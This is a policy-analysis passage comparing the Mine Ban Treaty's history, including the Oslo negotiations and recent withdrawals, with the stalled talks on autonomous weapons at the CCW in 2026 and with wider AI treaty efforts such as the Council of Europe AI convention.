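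Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal has no effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting in Geneva that December, which Ukraine did not attend. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". In their view, Ukraine is still bound, and any mines it lays are violations. They have no way to make it stop, and they asked it only to "further engage". They also expressed only "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking for itself and four Latin American countries, thought that response too weak.

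These cases show a real drawback of the text adopted at Oslo. A government that wanted mines for one border had to abandon the whole treaty, including the bans on production and transfer. And since a withdrawal cannot take effect while the country is at war, a government that fears an invasion has a reason to leave in peacetime. Finland's explanation for leaving fits this reasoning well.

However, none of the American proposals would clearly have solved the problem. The Korean exception would not have helped Finland or Poland, and a deferral would have expired long before 2025. A right to withdraw when attacked might have helped Ukraine, but it would have been less useful to a government that wanted to stockpile mines before an attack. Only a general exception for national defense would have satisfied all six countries, and it would also have allowed Russia to join the treaty and keep laying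 mines.

### If Oslo had accepted the deferral

Nobody can know what the other governments would have gained by accepting the nine-year delay, but later events suggest that the United States would have reached the deadline without what it considered a solution in Korea. Counted from December 1997, the nine years would have ended in December 2006. By then Bush had already given up the aim of joining, and in 2014 Obama's administration still said that it might need mines in Korea. At the deadline, the United States would have had to give up the mines anyway, break the treaty or leave it. Under the adopted text it could not have left while it was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, but its negotiators had insisted on an easier way out and would probably not have signed without one.

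All this assumes that the United States would have ratified the treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In April 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, with the Joint Chiefs in favor. In October 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 senators for and 51 against. The mine treaty would probably have fared more like the test-ban treaty. Senior commanders had opposed even a bill against new deployments, and the offer of a deferral had strained their relations with the White House. A deferral might have won some of them over, but Clinton had only three years to find 67 votes, and Bush would not have tried. The United States would most likely have signed the treaty without ratifying it. A signature alone obliges a government not to defeat a treaty's purpose, and a later president can disown it, as Bush did in 2002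 with Clinton's signature on the statute of the International Criminal Court.

Burke argued that joining the treaty would have a greater and more permanent effect than any policy, and later policy reversals support her argument. If the United States had ratified it, Trump could not have reopened the use of mines in 2020 by changing an internal policy, and Biden could not lawfully have sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

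Accepting the US demand would have let any member go on laying mines for nine years, including governments then fighting civil wars. That is a large concession for a US signature that probably would not have led to ratification, and on this evidence the conference was right to refuse. Countries that needed more time could stay outside the treaty until they were ready, without changing the rules for everyone else. The United States has had that option for 29 years. Finland and Poland used it and joined in 2012, although both have now left.

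## The lesson drawn for autonomous weapons and AI treaties

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons cite Oslo as a precedent because a majority there wrote strong rules without the consent of the most powerful country present. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. CCW members have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the same consensus rule that had kept the 1996 mine protocol weak. The fullest argument for negotiating outside the CCW is Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action*, written in 2022 with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It uses the Ottawa Process as its first model and credits campaigners at Oslo with helping to defeat the American proposals, including the "geographic exception" for Korea.

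In 1997, Australia's foreign minister raised the opposing worry, that the major mine producers would ignore the treaty. Japan's government has since made a similar argument about autonomous weapons.

### The case for leaving the CCW

Human Rights Watch attributes the deadlock in Geneva to a lack of common purpose, the consensus rule, the absence of deadlines and attempts to shut out campaigners. Most CCW members wanted binding rules by 2022, but Russia opposed new rules of any kind and a group led by the United States preferred voluntary principles. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva, and the meeting lost two of its five days. In July Russia and India tried to stop nongovernmental organizations from commenting on a draft report.

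The Ottawa Process had none of these problems. Because the governments with a vote had already endorsed a ban, they could spend their time on the details, and the deadline kept them moving. Human Rights Watch argues that the mere possibility of a two-thirds vote also encouraged them to compromise. It finds the same pattern in two later treaties. Norway began talks on a cluster munitions ban on the last day of a failed CCW conference in 2006, and 107 states adopted the treaty eighteen months later. In 2017 the treaty banning nuclear weapons passed with one vote against, which would have blocked it under a consensus rule.

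Human Rights Watch also calls these processes inclusive. They did include small states, survivors and campaigners, but the rule denying a vote to governments that opposed their aim made them less inclusive.

The last part of the 2022 report addresses the worry that military powers will stay away. The report accepts that having the developers of autonomous weapons in the talks can be valuable, and it would admit any state that committed itself to the common purpose. It notes that two-thirds of the producers and users of cluster munitions took part in the negotiations that banned them. The nuclear powers stayed away from the 2017 talks on banning nuclear weapons, but their absence removed the opposition to an ambitious text. The report also argues that a strong treaty can stigmatize a weapon and so influence countries that never join.

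The evidence for this reply is uneven. The cluster munition talks show that many governments will help ban a weapon they still own, although the United States, Russia and China did not. The nuclear treaty is a weaker precedent, because no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. The history of mines offers moderate support for the argument about stigma in the American case and very little in the Russian one.

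### The case for keeping the developers in the talks

According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), Japan told the United Nations in a May 2024 submission that in a harsh security environment only rules made by agreement would work, and that all the countries concerned had to take part, including those with advanced technology. Japan wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones and strongly supported staying in the CCW. The newspaper finds this reasonable. If Russia, China, North Korea and the United States stayed out of a protocol, the protocol would bind Japan and leave its neighbors' weapons unregulated.

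The mine treaty's recent history strengthens this argument. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left because they faced an army that the treaty did not bind. Al-Monitor (2026) mentioned those withdrawals as background to the March 2026 session on autonomous weapons. The session's chair, Robert in den Bosch, was struggling to get consensus even on nonbinding elements.

In a paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued instead that governments could revise a nonbinding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Governments can adopt a nonbinding commitment quickly, but they can drop it just as quickly, as American mine policy has shown several times since 1997.

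The best evidence for the CCW is its 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. Members agreed by consensus to ban them before any army had used them, and 111 states, including the United States, Russia and China, have since accepted the ban. However, blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon that no major army relied on.

CCW protocols bind only the states that accept them, so the United States and Russia could let other states adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and then decline to join it, as they did with the Mine Ban Treaty. But the CCW's consensus rule also lets them block such a protocol, even if they would never join it. Their presence in the talks is valuable only if it makes them more likely to accept the result.

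### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, had to decide what would follow three years of expert work. In September the experts had agreed on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument and about a dozen opposed. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because voting for a resolution commits a government to little.

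Members considered three main proposals. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted a five-year mandate for a nonbinding document, with a report to the next review conference in 2031.

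| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nonbinding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes the disruption to a dispute over the rights of observers. Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. By the middle of the week, 98 states had supported a binding instrument, according to the headline count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The CCW has 128 members, so if all 98 were members, they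 were more than three-quarters of the total, enough to win a vote under the Oslo rules.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how little effect that majority had. He sympathizes with the treaty's supporters, but his account is detailed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal to negotiate a protocol. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, the usual mark of disputed wording. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Others had qualified the purpose so that the new document would mainly clarify existing law.

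On Friday afternoon a closed meeting considered a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations. During the night the majority returned to a plain "protocol", then offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three on Saturday 21 November, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

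Under the final mandate, the expert group must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. According to 日本時事新聞, the official final document also requires the experts to consider whether the law needs further development and to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. Any recommendation will again need consensus.

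Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States got what they wanted is mostly right about Russia but overstates the American success, because the United States had asked for an expressly nonbinding document, with a first version only by the end of 2029. The new mandate also goes further than the one members agreed in 2023, which covered only the elements of an instrument. Still, the majority had asked for treaty negotiations and got more expert meetings. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

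At Oslo the United States could withhold only its own signature, and the other governments could decide that its demands were too much to accept in exchange. In Geneva, Russia could block the whole decision. The majority kept giving way because refusing Russia's demands would have left it with no mandate at all. Neither Russia nor the United States promised in return to accept any future rule, whereas the Americans at Oslo had at least said that they could sign if they got the delay and the other changes they wanted.

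The majority could still start separate talks, as Norway did in 2006. Løvold writes that states serious about the problem will now have to go elsewhere. No government appears to have announced such a process by early December 2026, and some will probably want to see the 2028 report first. The number of interested states is less of an obstacle than it was for mines. About 50 governments took full part in the first Ottawa meeting, while Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 that would negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

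### How far the comparison with mines holds

By 1997 mines had injured people in dozens of countries, and survivors could tell delegates what had happened to them. Victims of autonomous weapons are harder to identify, because a drone's wreckage seldom shows whether a person or a program chose the target. This makes it harder to build public pressure. A ban is still possible, since the CCW banned blinding lasers before they had any victims.

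The difference in military value is more serious. Anti-personnel mines were an old weapon that the United States was already giving up in part, and retired American generals called them inessential. Armies are only starting to learn what autonomy can do. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone would be useful in any war between modern armies. A ban would require governments to give up a weapon whose value is growing, and those that expect to fight Russia or China will want to know whether their opponent is giving it up too.

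Defining autonomous weapons is another problem. The Mine Ban Treaty defines a mine by its design, which stays the same however an army uses it. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW experts' working draft, describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The version the experts adopted in September 2026 excludes cases in which the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and the time. The same drone could therefore meet the definition on one mission but not on the next.

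Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are asking for only a partial ban. Human Rights Watch would prohibit weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and regulate the rest. The Red Cross also wants to ban systems whose behavior users cannot predict, a proposal that had wide support among the experts but did not get into their final text. Axworthy could refuse every exception because he wanted to ban all antipersonnel mines. Negotiators on autonomous weapons would have to draw a line between permitted and prohibited systems, and every phrase they used to define it could cause the kind of trouble that "or near" caused at Oslo.

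Verification would be harder for autonomous weapons than for mines. The mine treaty's inspection system is weak, but a government can at least count and destroy its stockpile of mines. Autonomy is largely software, so a government could show inspectors a remotely piloted drone and, the following week, load a program that lets it operate autonomously. Mines also have no civilian use, while the cameras, chips and software in an autonomous weapon have many, so a ban on making or trading those parts is not feasible.

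The comparison also depends on how many countries lead in the technology. Many countries could make mines, and most of the harm came from mines already in the ground. Cambodia could therefore become safer by clearing its fields, whether or not the United States signed. A limit on autonomous weapons gives a member much less protection if its likely attacker doesn't join. A treaty without the leading powers might still slow the spread of these weapons, because members would stop exporting them and would have reason to keep them from armed groups. That would be worthwhile, but it would probably do little about a war between major powers, which is the subject of Japan's argument.

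### AI treaties beyond weapons

Governments tried the opposite of the Oslo approach when they negotiated the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organization of 46 European states, let other countries join the talks, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The main dispute was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The European Union wanted it to, while the United States and several other governments wanted it to apply only to the public sector.

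The compromise favored the Americans. Each member must apply the convention's rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a member can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" of its own choosing, and it declares which option it has chosen. The convention does not cover national defense. Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and most research and development on systems not yet in use is also exempt.

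The United States signed on the day the convention opened, 5 September 2024, along with the European Union, the United Kingdom, Israel and several smaller European states. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. The concessions therefore won signatures, including the most important one, that of the United States. But they greatly weakened the treaty, because private companies build nearly all of the leading AI systems, and a member can comply while leaving most of their work under its existing rules. The US signature may also not lead to membership, because the Biden administration signed and a later president can decline to ratify. China and Russia took no part in the talks, so even this loose text did not bring in all the major powers.

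People who want firm limits on advanced AI have reopened the argument over strong terms versus broad participation. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, blamed the consensus principle for what he called an "empty agreement" in Geneva. His complaint was about weapons, but it would also apply to a wider AI treaty negotiated under the same rule. Others start with the great powers, as in a 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that fears the loss of human control over AI. The draft would restrict large-scale AI training through a coalition led by the United States and China.

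Starting with the United States and China makes sense if the danger comes from the most capable AI systems. American and Chinese companies build most of them, and if one escaped human control, the harm would spread beyond the country that had stayed outside the treaty. If a hundred governments without leading AI companies banned the training of such systems, the risk would hardly change. Verifying a ban on training may be somewhat easier than verifying one on autonomous weapons, because the largest models are trained in big data centers full of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. But most of the inspections would have to take place in the United States and China, so those two governments would have a veto in practice, whatever the voting rule.

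Smaller countries have more influence over how companies sell and use AI. A government can set conditions for products sold in its market, as the European Union does, even if its own country makes none, and foreign companies must comply or lose those customers. The countries that banned mines had no such leverage over the United States, which did not need to sell mines to them. A strong treaty among willing states could therefore restrain American companies even if the United States did not sign, at least on matters such as disclosure or surveillance, if the members' markets were large enough.
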